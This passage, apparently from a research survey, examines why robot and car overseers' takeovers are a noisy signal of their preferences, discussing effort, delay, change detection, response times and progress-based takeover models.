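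Time pressure pushes people further from the optimum. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, first asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from following or ignoring an automated car's suggestions. They then put two groups of 54 drivers in a simulator and used those ratings to compare the value of the drivers' decisions with the best value available. Drivers with more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best. Those with less time made simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a possible collision whatever the car recommended. For a driver who has two seconds, the cost formula would mostly measure haste. One way around this problem is to measure what people value separately from what they do, as this study did.

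### A model that includes the overseer's effort

Some learning methods already treat the decision to take over as depending on more than preference. In *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), the learner fits an explicit model of when a person steps in. The paper introduces the model with the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. People are likely to take over because they expect the robot to hit the jar and because a broken jar is a bad outcome. If the jar were plastic, they would be more inclined to let the robot carry on.

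The model works through the decision in four steps:

1. In state s, the person has in mind an action a that they would take themselves. Actions with a higher value Q(s, a) are more probable, but the person sometimes picks a worse one.
2. The person predicts what the robot will do, since they have to decide before they see it act. This prediction is their *mental model* of the robot, and it gives the robot's next action an expected value.
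3. The person compares the two values and subtracts a number e for the effort of taking over.
4. The result determines the probability of a takeover:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − e)

Here a high Q is good, unlike in the method of Spencer and colleagues. Φ(y) is the share of a bell curve that lies below y, so it reverses the function z used to calculate d′. If the person's action is better by exactly e, the probability is 50%. If it is better by e + 1, the probability is 84%. (Korkmaz and Bıyık write the effort term as c, which would clash with the criterion.)

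The learner doesn't need to know the values directly because, under the first step, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the log probabilities of the person choosing them. It can therefore train one neural network to predict the person's actions and another to represent their mental model. It adjusts both until the formula predicts the recorded takeovers and silences, while also training the first network to match the recorded corrections. The first network then becomes the robot's new policy.

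This makes good use of limited data. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, a real robot arm could fit an octagonal block through a hole 80% of the time. In a study with ten people, who controlled the robot about 30–40% of the time, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained only on earlier takeovers.

The effort term is the weak point for anyone who wants to learn preferences. Korkmaz and Bıyık did not measure it or estimate it from the log. In the simulations they adjusted it by hand so that takeovers stayed below 30%, which they considered realistic. A change in effort and a change in values can have exactly the same effect:

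| | Value of own action | Expected value of robot's action | Effort | Takeover probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Φ(1) = 84% |
| Overseer 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Φ(1) = 84% |

Overseer 2 rates the robot's action twice as far below their own as Overseer 1 does, but finds it harder to step in. If the designer sets the effort at 1 for both, the learner will underestimate how much Overseer 2 objects. Someone with a wrong mental model of the robot could also have the same probability of taking over, for example if they care little about the task but expect the robot to do something terrible.

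The corrections partly restrict this trade-off, because the network that supplies the values must also predict what people do once they have control. An engineer could restrict it further by including situations in which the robot is certain to do what the person would have done and the person knows it. In those situations the two values are equal, so the takeover rate depends only on effort.

The simulations could not have exposed a wrong model of the overseer, because the simulated people took over according to the same formula that the learner assumed. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that the formula uses only the current state, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. They acknowledge, too, that it assumes people predict the robot's behavior accurately.

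### Why more behaviour does not settle the matter

A log alone cannot separate preference from error, however long it is, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

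Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person for longer does not help to identify the reward function, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

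Applied to the peg episode, the theorem allows at least three accounts of an overseer who always stops the arm when it drifts to the right:

- They want the peg in the left hole and act sensibly.
- They want it in the right hole and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve it.
- They want nothing at all and grab the arm out of habit.

Only the first seems reasonable, but all three predict the same log. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails too. The second account takes the first and reverses both the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to its length. The third needs only a description of the behaviour, so it may well be shorter than an account with realistic human wants and biases. They conclude that the observer has to add *normative assumptions*, meaning claims about what people want or how they go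 wrong that no amount of observed behaviour could establish.

The argument about simplicity is disputable. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases would be long, but it might still be the shortest way to generate everything they do. A similar argument would seem to show that physicists cannot separate the laws of nature from the conditions in which the universe began. This objection has some force against the account with no wants, but less against the reversed account, which is about as short as the original however long the original is.

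The practical consequences are milder than the theorem may suggest. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says the theorem does not mean that we can know nothing about what people want. In his optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases are enough for an algorithm to make sense of everything else people have written about preferences. In his pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect only one of the two. An engineer could try this by asking overseers to judge recordings of runs in which they took over and runs in which they did not.

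*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the theorem and gets the missing information from cases in which the researcher already knows what people want. The method learns from these cases how people act on what they want, then applies the result to new cases. For overseers, the known cases could come from a practice session with fixed points for misses and false alarms, like the one Douer and Meyer ran.

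An overseer who is still learning the job poses another problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose choices become as good as possible in the long run, with no other restriction on their mistakes. Their behaviour reveals which action they prefer in each situation, but generally not how they rank the others. Inferring more requires a specific model of their mistakes, such as the rule in the first step of Korkmaz and Bıyık's model.

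### A ratio of costs, under stated beliefs

The five premises already contain very strong normative assumptions, but weaker ones are enough to learn something useful. If the overseer wants to avoid both misses and false alarms, and chooses a cut-off sensibly given what they believe, we can infer from that cut-off how they weigh one error against the other.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out when such an inference succeeds. They show that, for a yes-or-no decision, how bad a person considers each kind of error affects behaviour only through the probability of failure at which they start to act. This threshold equals C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss), where C_FA and C_miss measure how bad the person considers a false alarm and a miss. Someone who considers a miss 8 times as bad as a false alarm should take over when the chance of failure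 passes 11%. If they consider a false alarm 12 times as bad as a miss, they should wait until it passes 92%.

These two people behave identically when the arm is plainly on course or plainly about to fail. They differ only on the doubtful runs in between, so an engineer learns more about costs from ambiguous behaviour than from obvious faults. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the costs cannot be recovered without uncertainty. With uncertainty, an analyst needs fewer decisions to reach a given precision when more cases lie close to the person's threshold. They extend the result to some people who decide imperfectly, for example by ignoring part of the evidence, as long as those people use the best rule available within that limitation. The analysis still assumes that both the person and the analyst know how the evidence relates to the outcome.

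Engineers can rarely be sure how likely an overseer thinks failure is, but they can ask for a range and apply the formula to both ends. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5, which gives a β of 0.37, and says that between 10% and 30% of runs would fail. If they act optimally, they consider a miss between 6 and 24 times as bad as a false alarm. The range is wide, but all of it implies that they mind failures more than needless stoppages.

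Even a precise ratio only compares the drawbacks of taking over with those of staying silent, which include tired arms and a manager's complaints about stoppages. Two overseers can therefore have different ratios even if they would rank every movement of the robot arm in the same order. An engineer also can't infer from the ratio whether either overseer would prefer the peg to go in slowly or quickly.

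## Delay: what happens between the mistake and the takeover

The third premise of the usual inference is that overseers act as soon as the machine's behaviour becomes bad. In the peg episode, the overseer grabbed the arm four seconds after it began to drift. If this *takeover delay* were always four seconds, engineers could subtract it and the false premise would do little harm. But the delay varies a great deal, often for reasons that have little to do with preference.

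Suppose the overseer spent the first half second of the four looking elsewhere. For the next second and a half, they watched the arm but weren't sure it was off course. Once they felt sure, they waited a second to see whether it would correct itself. They spent the last second reaching for the arm. The delay is the total time they spent noticing, gathering evidence, waiting by choice, and moving.

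Only the wait directly reflects how much deviation the overseer chooses to allow. The time spent gathering evidence depends partly on preference, because an overseer who hates needless stoppages will want to be surer before acting, but it also depends on how good their view is. The time taken to notice the mistake depends on their attention, and the time taken to move depends on where their hands are.

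### How long drivers take

The best measurements of takeover delay come from cars. Most driving researchers study prompted takeovers, in which the car asks the driver to take control and the delay is measured from that request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all run in simulators. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. About 93% of these averages came from conditions with a request.

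Takeover times from real cars can be quite different. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. They also found that takeover times are usually right-skewed, meaning a minority of drivers take much longer than average. An engineer who subtracts the average delay from every takeover will subtract far too little from some of them.

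A takeover request alerts the driver, so response times after a request mostly measure deciding and moving. An overseer gets no such alert when a robot arm drifts towards the wrong hole. Driving researchers call a fault without a warning a *silent failure*. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Awareness to Intent* that silent failures are probably more common than announced ones in cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision, although most research has concentrated on requests.

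It is hard to establish how much time a request saves. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, drivers took over 0.58 seconds sooner with a request than without one. Across all studies, however, the average takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without (2.40 seconds), probably because studies without a request mostly told drivers to keep watching the road, while studies with one often let them read or use a phone. The comparison within studies is the better guide because it holds such conditions fixed. Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covered 51 studies and associated requests with a 64.7% shorter takeover time, a much larger effect than 0.58 seconds out of 2.72.

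Other comparisons help to show where the time goes:

- Noticing: *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey, cites an experiment in which drivers detected 49% of hazards when they had six seconds to take over and 29% when they had three.
- Moving: holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover in the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator study of 32 drivers in which getting their hands back on the wheel was a distinct part of the delay. Steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, and every driver left the lane.
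- Waiting: drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when the situation allowed them more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. People who have time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

To measure a delay from the moment a fault begins, researchers have to create the fault themselves. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) did this in a driving simulator for *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Participants supervised a car on a bend, with instructions to keep it within the road edges. At some point the researchers added a constant steering error, which made the car drift outwards or inwards at a speed that varied from trial to trial. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

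Participants waited about 0.64 seconds longer to take over for each extra second before the car would have left the road. According to the fitted line, drivers took over after about 1.6 seconds when the car would have left the road in 3 seconds, and after about 3.5 seconds when it would have left in 6. These delays would have been equal if drivers had a fixed reaction time, and 3 seconds apart if they kept a fixed safety margin. The actual difference falls between the two, and Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers respond to accumulated error, so that a small error over a long time can count as much as a large error over a short time.

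Individuals were also inconsistent. Variation within the same person accounted for about 61% of the spread in how much time remained at takeover, and differences between people for about 35%. Subtracting each overseer's average delay would therefore leave most of the variation. The sample was small, so these shares are approximate. The longest delays are also missing from the data, because about 14% of trials ended before the participant took over.

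On real roads nobody controls when a fault starts, and even the moment of takeover can be hard to determine. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. Many had no takeover request to measure from, so the researchers timed events from the moment the driving assistance switched off. In 65.6% of the reviewed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before then. A log that records only who was in control would place these takeovers too late.

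Danger also tends to keep growing after the human takes control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The log may therefore record the most dangerous moments of a machine's mistake as human driving.

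### Why even a perfect watcher is late

Even an overseer who never looked away, never chose to wait and moved instantly would take over late, because a single glance rarely proves that something is wrong. Statisticians call the problem of telling from noisy observations, as they arrive, that a process has changed *change detection*.

A standard solution is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let x_n be what the overseer sees on their nth look at the machine. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, f(x_n | bad) / f(x_n | fine), is positive when the look suggests a fault and negative when it suggests that all is well. The rule keeps a running total, Z:

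Z_n = max{0, Z_{n−1} + log[f(x_n | bad) / f(x_n | fine)]}

The overseer takes over when Z reaches a threshold, h. Suppose h is 2 and six looks contribute +0.8, −0.5, −0.6, +0.9, +0.7 and +0.6. Z rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.3. The third look would take it below zero, so it restarts at 0. It then climbs to 0.9, 1.6 and 2.2, and the overseer takes over on the sixth look. Without the restart, a long period of good behaviour would push Z far below zero, and a later fault would take much longer to detect.

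Let D be the average amount each look adds to the total once the machine is misbehaving. D is larger when the overseer has a better view. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, D equals d′²/2, where d′ is the overseer's sensitivity in a single look. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) gives the rule's guarantees. The expected delay is about h/D looks, plus a correction that depends on how variable the evidence is. If nothing is wrong, the average time until a false alarm is at least e^h looks.

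Consider two overseers who look at the arm every 0.4 seconds:

| | Careful overseer, clear view | Hasty overseer, poor view |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, h | 6.9 | 3.45 |
| Evidence per look, D | 0.69 | 0.345 |
| Expected delay, h/D | 10 looks (4 seconds) | 10 looks (4 seconds) |
| Least average time to a false alarm, e^h | 1,000 looks (almost 7 minutes) | 32 looks (13 seconds) |

Both overseers take over about four seconds after the drift begins. One demands twice as much evidence as the other but gets twice as much from each look. An engineer who sees only the delays can't tell which overseer is which, even with an exact record of when each drift began. The frequency of false alarms would distinguish them. The figures in the last row are lower bounds. A standard approximation for bell-curve evidence gives roughly 5,600 and 220 looks, with both delays still close to 10 looks.

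The same arithmetic shows how a learner could mistake a better camera for a stricter overseer. If the new camera doubles the careful overseer's D to 1.38, their delay falls from ten looks to five. The takeover now comes two seconds earlier, when the arm has drifted less. A learner that treats the takeover point as the limit of what the overseer will accept would conclude that the overseer had become less tolerant, though their preference has not changed.

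A better rule would not remove the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies change detection to the point where a language model starts making things up, gives an intuitive reason. To keep false alarms γ steps apart on average, a detector needs about ln γ units of evidence before acting, and each step after the change supplies only D units. The best achievable delay is therefore about ln γ / D when false alarms are rare. For the careful overseer, with γ at 1,000 and D at 0.69, this is ten looks. An overseer with an imperfect view could satisfy the third premise only by raising false alarms constantly, which would violate the fifth.

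The CUSUM rule is a reasonable first model of attentive supervision, although people don't literally add up logarithms and the rule assumes that the overseer knows both probability curves. Wang and Zhou cite studies of real near-collisions in which models based on accumulated evidence, or on a threshold for how fast the vehicle ahead seems to grow, gave a better description of when drivers began to brake than a fixed reaction time did.

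### The case for reading preference from timing

Economists and psychologists infer preferences from how long people take to choose. One good reason is that how often someone chooses an option doesn't always show which option they value more on average. Someone who picks tea over coffee on 60% of mornings may value tea more, but they may instead lean slightly towards tea on most mornings and strongly crave coffee on the rest, in which case they value coffee more on average.

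Response times can separate them if people choose faster when they care more. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proves that a simple condition on response times is enough to reveal a preference, however randomly the value people place on each option varies. The tea drinker meets the condition if they have chosen tea within one second on at least as many mornings as they have chosen coffee within one second, and the same holds for every other time limit. If so, they prefer tea. If most of the fast choices are for coffee, the condition fails and the 60% figure is not enough to establish a preference for tea.

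The most widely used model of such choices is the *drift-diffusion model*. Evidence starts at a midpoint and moves randomly between two boundaries, one for each option, until it reaches one of them. The average speed of this movement, called the drift rate, is higher when the preference is stronger. With each boundary one unit from the start and a standard amount of noise, the model predicts:

| Drift rate | Preferred option chosen | Average time (arbitrary units) |
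|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 0.17 |

The preference doubles in strength between the last two rows. The average time halves, but the choices change so little that an analyst would need thousands of them to detect the difference. This is why *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds response times especially informative when preferences are strong.

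Researchers have since used this idea to train AI systems from human comparisons. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices with response times so that small errors in the timing model don't bias the learned preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach beyond the drift-diffusion model. When many people with different preferences label the same data, their choices alone may not reveal the average strength of preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses their response times to estimate it.

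A takeover also resembles a timed choice, in that the overseer accumulates evidence up to a threshold when deciding whether to intervene or leave the machine alone. By analogy, a quick takeover would indicate a strong objection, but the analogy fails in several ways.

The most obvious difference between a choice experiment and a takeover log is that the log usually doesn't show when the reaction time started. A choice experiment records when both options appear on the screen. The corresponding moment in a takeover is the onset of the fault, and without it an engineer can't tell a slow reaction to an early fault from a quick reaction to a late one.

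Choice experiments also record both answers. In the drift-diffusion model, a cautious person has boundaries that are further apart, which makes them slower but more consistent. The share of choices that go each way therefore helps separate caution from strength of preference. When an overseer looks at the arm and decides that nothing is wrong, there is no timed record of that decision. False alarms could supply some of the missing information, as they did for the two overseers with equal delays, but the engineer would first have to identify them.

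When overseers wait deliberately, the one with the stronger preference may even take over later. Suppose one overseer cares a great deal about the task but knows that the arm often corrects itself, so they watch it drift for three seconds, with a hand ready, before taking over. Another hardly cares but grabs the arm at once because they are bored.

Finally, the timing may reflect the situation more than the person. Everyone in the experiment by Mole and colleagues had the same instruction, yet their delays differed by seconds depending on how fast the car drifted. Someone who took over after 1.5 seconds did not necessarily want the car in its lane more than someone who took over after 3.5. The quicker takeover does suggest a more urgent fault, but an engineer could have seen that from a record of the car's position.

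Response times are most useful where engineers can copy the conditions of a choice experiment. They can insert faults at recorded moments, give every overseer the same view and ask them not to wait. Varying the speed of the drift can also help separate delay from tolerance.

### Moving the blame back in time

Most existing logs come from ordinary operation, and engineers have tried to correct for delay afterward. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced an early method, TAMER, in 2009. A person watched a software agent play a game and pressed buttons to signal approval or disapproval. Because the signal arrived slightly late, TAMER divided the credit or blame among several earlier steps, weighting each by the probability that a person would have taken that long to respond to it.

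Applying this idea to takeovers needs some care. TAMER's rule asks which step the person was reacting to. A drifting arm is bad at every step after the onset, so the better question is whether the drift had begun by a given moment. Suppose the delay is under one second in 10% of takeovers, between one and two seconds in 40%, between two and three in 30%, and between three and four in 20%. If the onset could equally well have come at any time, the two questions have different answers:

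| Period before the takeover | Chance that the onset fell in this period | Chance that the drift had begun by the start of this period |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 seconds | 10% | 90% |
| 1–2 seconds | 40% | 50% |
| 2–3 seconds | 30% | 20% |
| 3–4 seconds | 20% | 0% |

Dividing the blame by the middle column would assign only a tenth of it to the last second, even though the arm was almost certainly off course then. The right-hand column gives a better label for a lasting fault. But both columns require knowing the distribution of delays, and the driving studies suggest that it changes with the urgency of the fault and with what the overseer is doing.

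A 2020 technique called backtracking changes the recorded actions rather than how blame is assigned to them. The system stores the machine's last few actions and, when the overseer takes over, replaces them with a gradual transition from the oldest stored action to the overseer's first correction. If a car was steering straight and the driver then turned sharply left, the new record shows the car starting to turn left a little earlier. In a driving simulator, backtracking let a car drive for longer and farther before it needed help.

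Backtracking uses a fixed period, so it goes back too far after a quick takeover and not far enough after a slow one. It also adds actions that nobody took. For example, starting a left turn two seconds earlier may be what the driver would have wanted, but it could be wrong if the obstacle was not yet there.

### Asking overseers how late they were

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, ask the overseer instead. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, builds on one by Spencer and colleagues, which marks part of the run as bad. When delays are long, that part must be long too, so it will contain both good and bad behaviour.

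The method starts from a model of when people act. The overseer assigns a private cost, c*(s, a), to each action the machine takes, and adds up the costs over the last w steps. They take over when the total exceeds a threshold, α:

c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α

If each step of a slow drift costs 0.25, an overseer with a threshold of 1 takes over at the fifth step and one with a threshold of 3 at the thirteenth. A sudden error that costs 5 makes both take over immediately. This resembles the CUSUM rule, except that the overseer accumulates the cost of errors rather than evidence that an error has occurred. It also has the same ambiguity, because doubling both the threshold and the cost of each step leaves the delay unchanged.

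Zhu and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by asking for the threshold. After each takeover, the overseer chooses one of four levels:

1. The machine made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It made a significant mistake that would have led to a crash within ten steps, slowed down substantially or missed a clear opportunity to complete the task.
3. It was in a critical state and would have failed without immediate help.
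4. It had already crashed, or the overseer took over too late to save it.

People are poor at estimating delays in seconds, but Zhu and colleagues expect them to know roughly how late they were. Overseers can also report this after all the data has been collected, so asking them need not interrupt their work.

The learner then compares pairs of segments, each w steps long. One segment ended in a takeover and the other passed in silence. The usual inference would always rank the first as worse. Learning from Delayed Interventions does so only if the threshold for the taken-over segment was at least as high as the threshold for the silent one. The reason is a short chain of inequalities:

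cost of taken-over segment > its threshold ≥ threshold of silent segment ≥ cost of silent segment

Suppose an attentive overseer with a threshold of 1 stops a car for a small wobble. Later, the overseer is distracted, has a threshold of 3, and lets the car swerve between lanes. The wobble's badness was above 1 and the swerve's was at most 3, so either could be worse. The middle link in the chain fails, and the learner draws no conclusion. If the overseer had stopped the car at a threshold of 3 and let it continue at a threshold of 1, all three links would hold.

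The learner uses many such pairs to fit a cost for every action. It uses a standard formula in which the probability that one segment is worse than another rises with the difference between their total costs. Rankings alone do not constrain the costs enough, so the learner also adds random errors to actions that the overseer performed and learns to assign each altered action a cost equal to the size of its error. The final policy copies the overseer's corrections and avoids actions with high costs elsewhere.

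Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human overseers on three simulated driving tasks. The fourth task was controlling a simulated humanoid body, which was too difficult for people, so they used a simulated overseer. The table compares the method with HG-DAgger and with Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning. A run counts as failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

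| Task and overseer | Result | Learning from Delayed Interventions | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, human | Failed runs | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| | Distance travelled | 928 | 510 | 130 |
| Roundabout, human | Failed runs | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| | Completed runs | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Intersection, human | Failed runs | 40% | 45% | 44% |
| | Completed runs | 51% | 52% | 48% |
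| Humanoid, simulated | Reward | 3,863 | 3,344 | 2,433 |

On the highway, Expert Intervention Learning drove fastest and failed every time. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the method treating driving without a takeover as acceptable, so when takeovers come late, it learns to accept the bad driving that precedes them. The new method's advantage is much smaller at the intersection, where stuck vehicles often blocked the road and limited how many runs any driver could complete. On the humanoid task, the new method scored only slightly above one that learned from direct comparisons between pairs of segments (3,863 against 3,739, with standard deviations above 300).

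Part of the highway advantage came from extra data. The new method also learned from unsupervised runs, with crashes automatically given the highest threshold. Without those runs, its failure rate was 50%, still well below HG-DAgger's 85%.

During data collection, Zhu and colleagues gave each overseer a target threshold and raised it as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. When the learner used these targets instead of what the overseers reported, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. People evidently knew something about their own lateness that was missing from the experimenters' instructions. Some of the delay was staged because overseers were given targets, although Zhu and colleagues also saw them react late or wait for the car to recover without being told to. They do not report how many people took part.

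With a simulated overseer, Zhu and colleagues could test the effect of delay more cleanly. They trained HG-DAgger on three humanoid datasets of equal size that differed in how late the takeovers came. Average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. Late corrections show a machine how to recover from trouble but give it fewer examples of how to avoid it.

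The reported threshold is a limited measure of preference. A distracted overseer and a tolerant one can both let a car reach a critical state, and both would choose level 3. Their answer shows how bad the situation had become, but not whether they had accepted the earlier deviation or missed it. Overseers report a threshold only after a takeover, but the method also needs one for silent segments, so it has to assume how attentive they were during those segments. Level 2 covers both a car that is about to crash and one that has merely slowed down, although an overseer may take over from the slow car because it is making no progress, without having seen a particular mistake.

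## What prompts a takeover: a single fault or a run of poor progress

A driver who takes over from a car that is making no headway may not be able to say when it went wrong. Suppose the car has waited behind a parked van for twenty seconds. It has done nothing dangerous, but the driver is tired of waiting. A learner that marks the last second before the takeover as bad would penalise behaviour no different from that of the previous nineteen.

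Many models of takeover cannot represent such a case because they are *Markovian*, meaning the chance of a takeover depends only on the present situation and the machine's present action. Kelly and colleagues' gating function and the formula in MILE are both Markovian. Under such a rule, an overseer is as likely to stop a robot arm that has just begun to hover over a hole as one that has hovered there for ten seconds.

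How restrictive the Markov assumption is depends on what the state includes. If the state records how long the robot arm has hovered, a rule for taking over after a long hover is also Markovian. In practice, an engineer has to work out how much recent history a learner needs to explain why people take over.

### Value gained over the last few steps

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied this with eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and could take control with a joystick-like device. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 control steps. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

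The researchers needed a standard for judging the robot's behaviour, so they trained a separate agent on each task and used its value function, V*. The agent earned a reward only for finishing the task, which means that V* reflects how far away success is:

V*(s) ≈ γ^d

Here d is the number of steps the agent would need to finish from situation s, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The value rises towards 1 as the robot approaches success.

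They then compared the moments when people took over with other moments, using two measures:

- Action quality is the value of the robot's action divided by the value of the best action in the same situation.
- Progress is V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), the value gained over the last k steps.

Action quality was nearly the same at takeovers as elsewhere, but progress was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that people step in when a robot stalls, not when it makes one poor move, and that Markovian models misrepresent this behavior.

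Their alternative is a simple model of when people take over:

P(takeover) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

The threshold δ is the least progress the overseer will put up with. α and β are the chances of a takeover when progress is below and above it. The researchers chose k and δ to fit the human data, trying windows of up to 32 steps, and used the same values for all participants and tasks. They then tested the model on data they had held back:

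| Prediction based on | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the present action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance, at the human takeover rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress predicts takeovers best, but more than four in five of its predictions are wrong.

The model worked much better for its intended purpose, standing in for people when researchers test learning algorithms. Four people supervised a simulated robot as it learned two tasks with each of six algorithms, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by their final success rates. Simulated overseers that followed the progress model produced the same ranking, while those that reacted to the quality of each action ranked HG-DAgger too high. If all orders were equally likely, a perfect match would have a 1 in 720 chance. Still, the model ranked the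 six algorithms correctly despite being wrong about most individual moments.

### Other explanations for the stall

The comparison favours progress, because a stall changes action quality much less. Suppose γ is 0.99. An arm that stands still for one step will finish one step later than it could have, so its action quality is 0.99 instead of 1. If the arm has 60 steps left and stands still for 20 of them, its value stays at 0.55, when perfect behaviour would have raised it to 0.67. The stall therefore makes a difference of 0.01 to action quality at each step, but 0.12 to progress over the 20 steps. Action quality would look almost flat even if people minded every wasted step. The prediction test is less affected, because a suitable threshold can pick up small differences, and progress did better there too.

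A late reaction to a single fault would also look like stalled progress. Suppose 31 of the last 32 steps each brought the arm one step closer to success, but one slip early in this window set it back by 15. The net gain is 16 steps, half of the 32 that flawless movement would have gained. If the overseer needed a second and a half to respond to the slip, the arm was behaving perfectly when they took over. This overseer follows a Markovian rule with a delay, yet the data would show good action quality and poor progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that corrections can lag behind the behaviour that prompted them. An overseer who needs several looks to be sure of a fault would produce a similar pattern.

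An engineer could tell these explanations apart by scripting the robot's behaviour. An overseer who reacts late to single faults would often take over after a slip even if the robot recovered at once, while one who tracks progress would take over from a robot that hovered without making any identifiable mistake.

Another difficulty is that V* comes from a trained agent rather than from the overseers. If the agent has learned to grasp a can from the left, V* may fall when a robot moves round to the right, even if its overseer is content. The participants' corrections suggest that such mismatches occur. By the agent's standard, 30% of the stretches under human control moved the robot further from success, and 83% made slower progress than the agent would have. Some of this was probably due to clumsiness with the controls, but Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people and the fully trained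 robot often favoured different ways of doing the task, such as grasping from opposite sides.

The participants' instructions may also have influenced the result. According to an appendix, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If the researchers used those words to explain the task, the finding partly reflects the instructions.

The evidence about corrections shaped the learning method, Q-OIL. It gives the robot a bonus for actions taken under human control, which encourages it to explore what people did without treating their actions as ideal. An ordinary value function would pass part of this bonus back to the steps before the takeover, so the robot would learn to value the behaviour that made someone step in. Q-OIL prevents this by estimating the value of later steps with a second value function that ignores the bonus.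 On a task in which two arms had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts. The strongest rival method, which lacked the bonus, never completed the task.

### Which movements lead to a correction

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), researchers at Yale, examined the timing of corrections in a setting where they knew exactly what the robot would have done next. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* analyses 7,435 attempts by the scripted arm that placed shapes in coloured holes. The data cover 120 people and 3,585 corrections, and the analysis uses only the first correction in each attempt.

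The researchers described the robot's path at each moment with seven features:

- whether it was moving in the direction of a smooth path to the correct hole
- how far it was from where that smooth path would soon take it
- whether it was moving straight towards the hole
- whether its direction had changed since the previous step
- how clearly its motion revealed its goal
- its distance from the hole
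- how much its latest movement had lengthened the total path

The last feature reflects the usual assumption in this field that people become more likely to correct a robot as its behaviour becomes less efficient. Wang and colleagues trained one neural network on all seven features and another on that feature alone. The seven-feature network was better at predicting whether a correction would come. It was also better at predicting when, except in the smallest data set, which contained only corrections from the first 70% of the path.

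No single feature accounted for the advantage. Removing the efficiency feature made predictions worse for most sets of corrections, and removing straight movement towards the hole made them worse for some. Removing the distance to the hole made them better, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that people pay less attention to distance than to how the robot moves. This seems to conflict with the finding that people respond to a lack of progress, but the scripted robot kept moving along its path, so there were few stalls to notice. A network can also predict better without a feature simply because it had learned accidental patterns from it.

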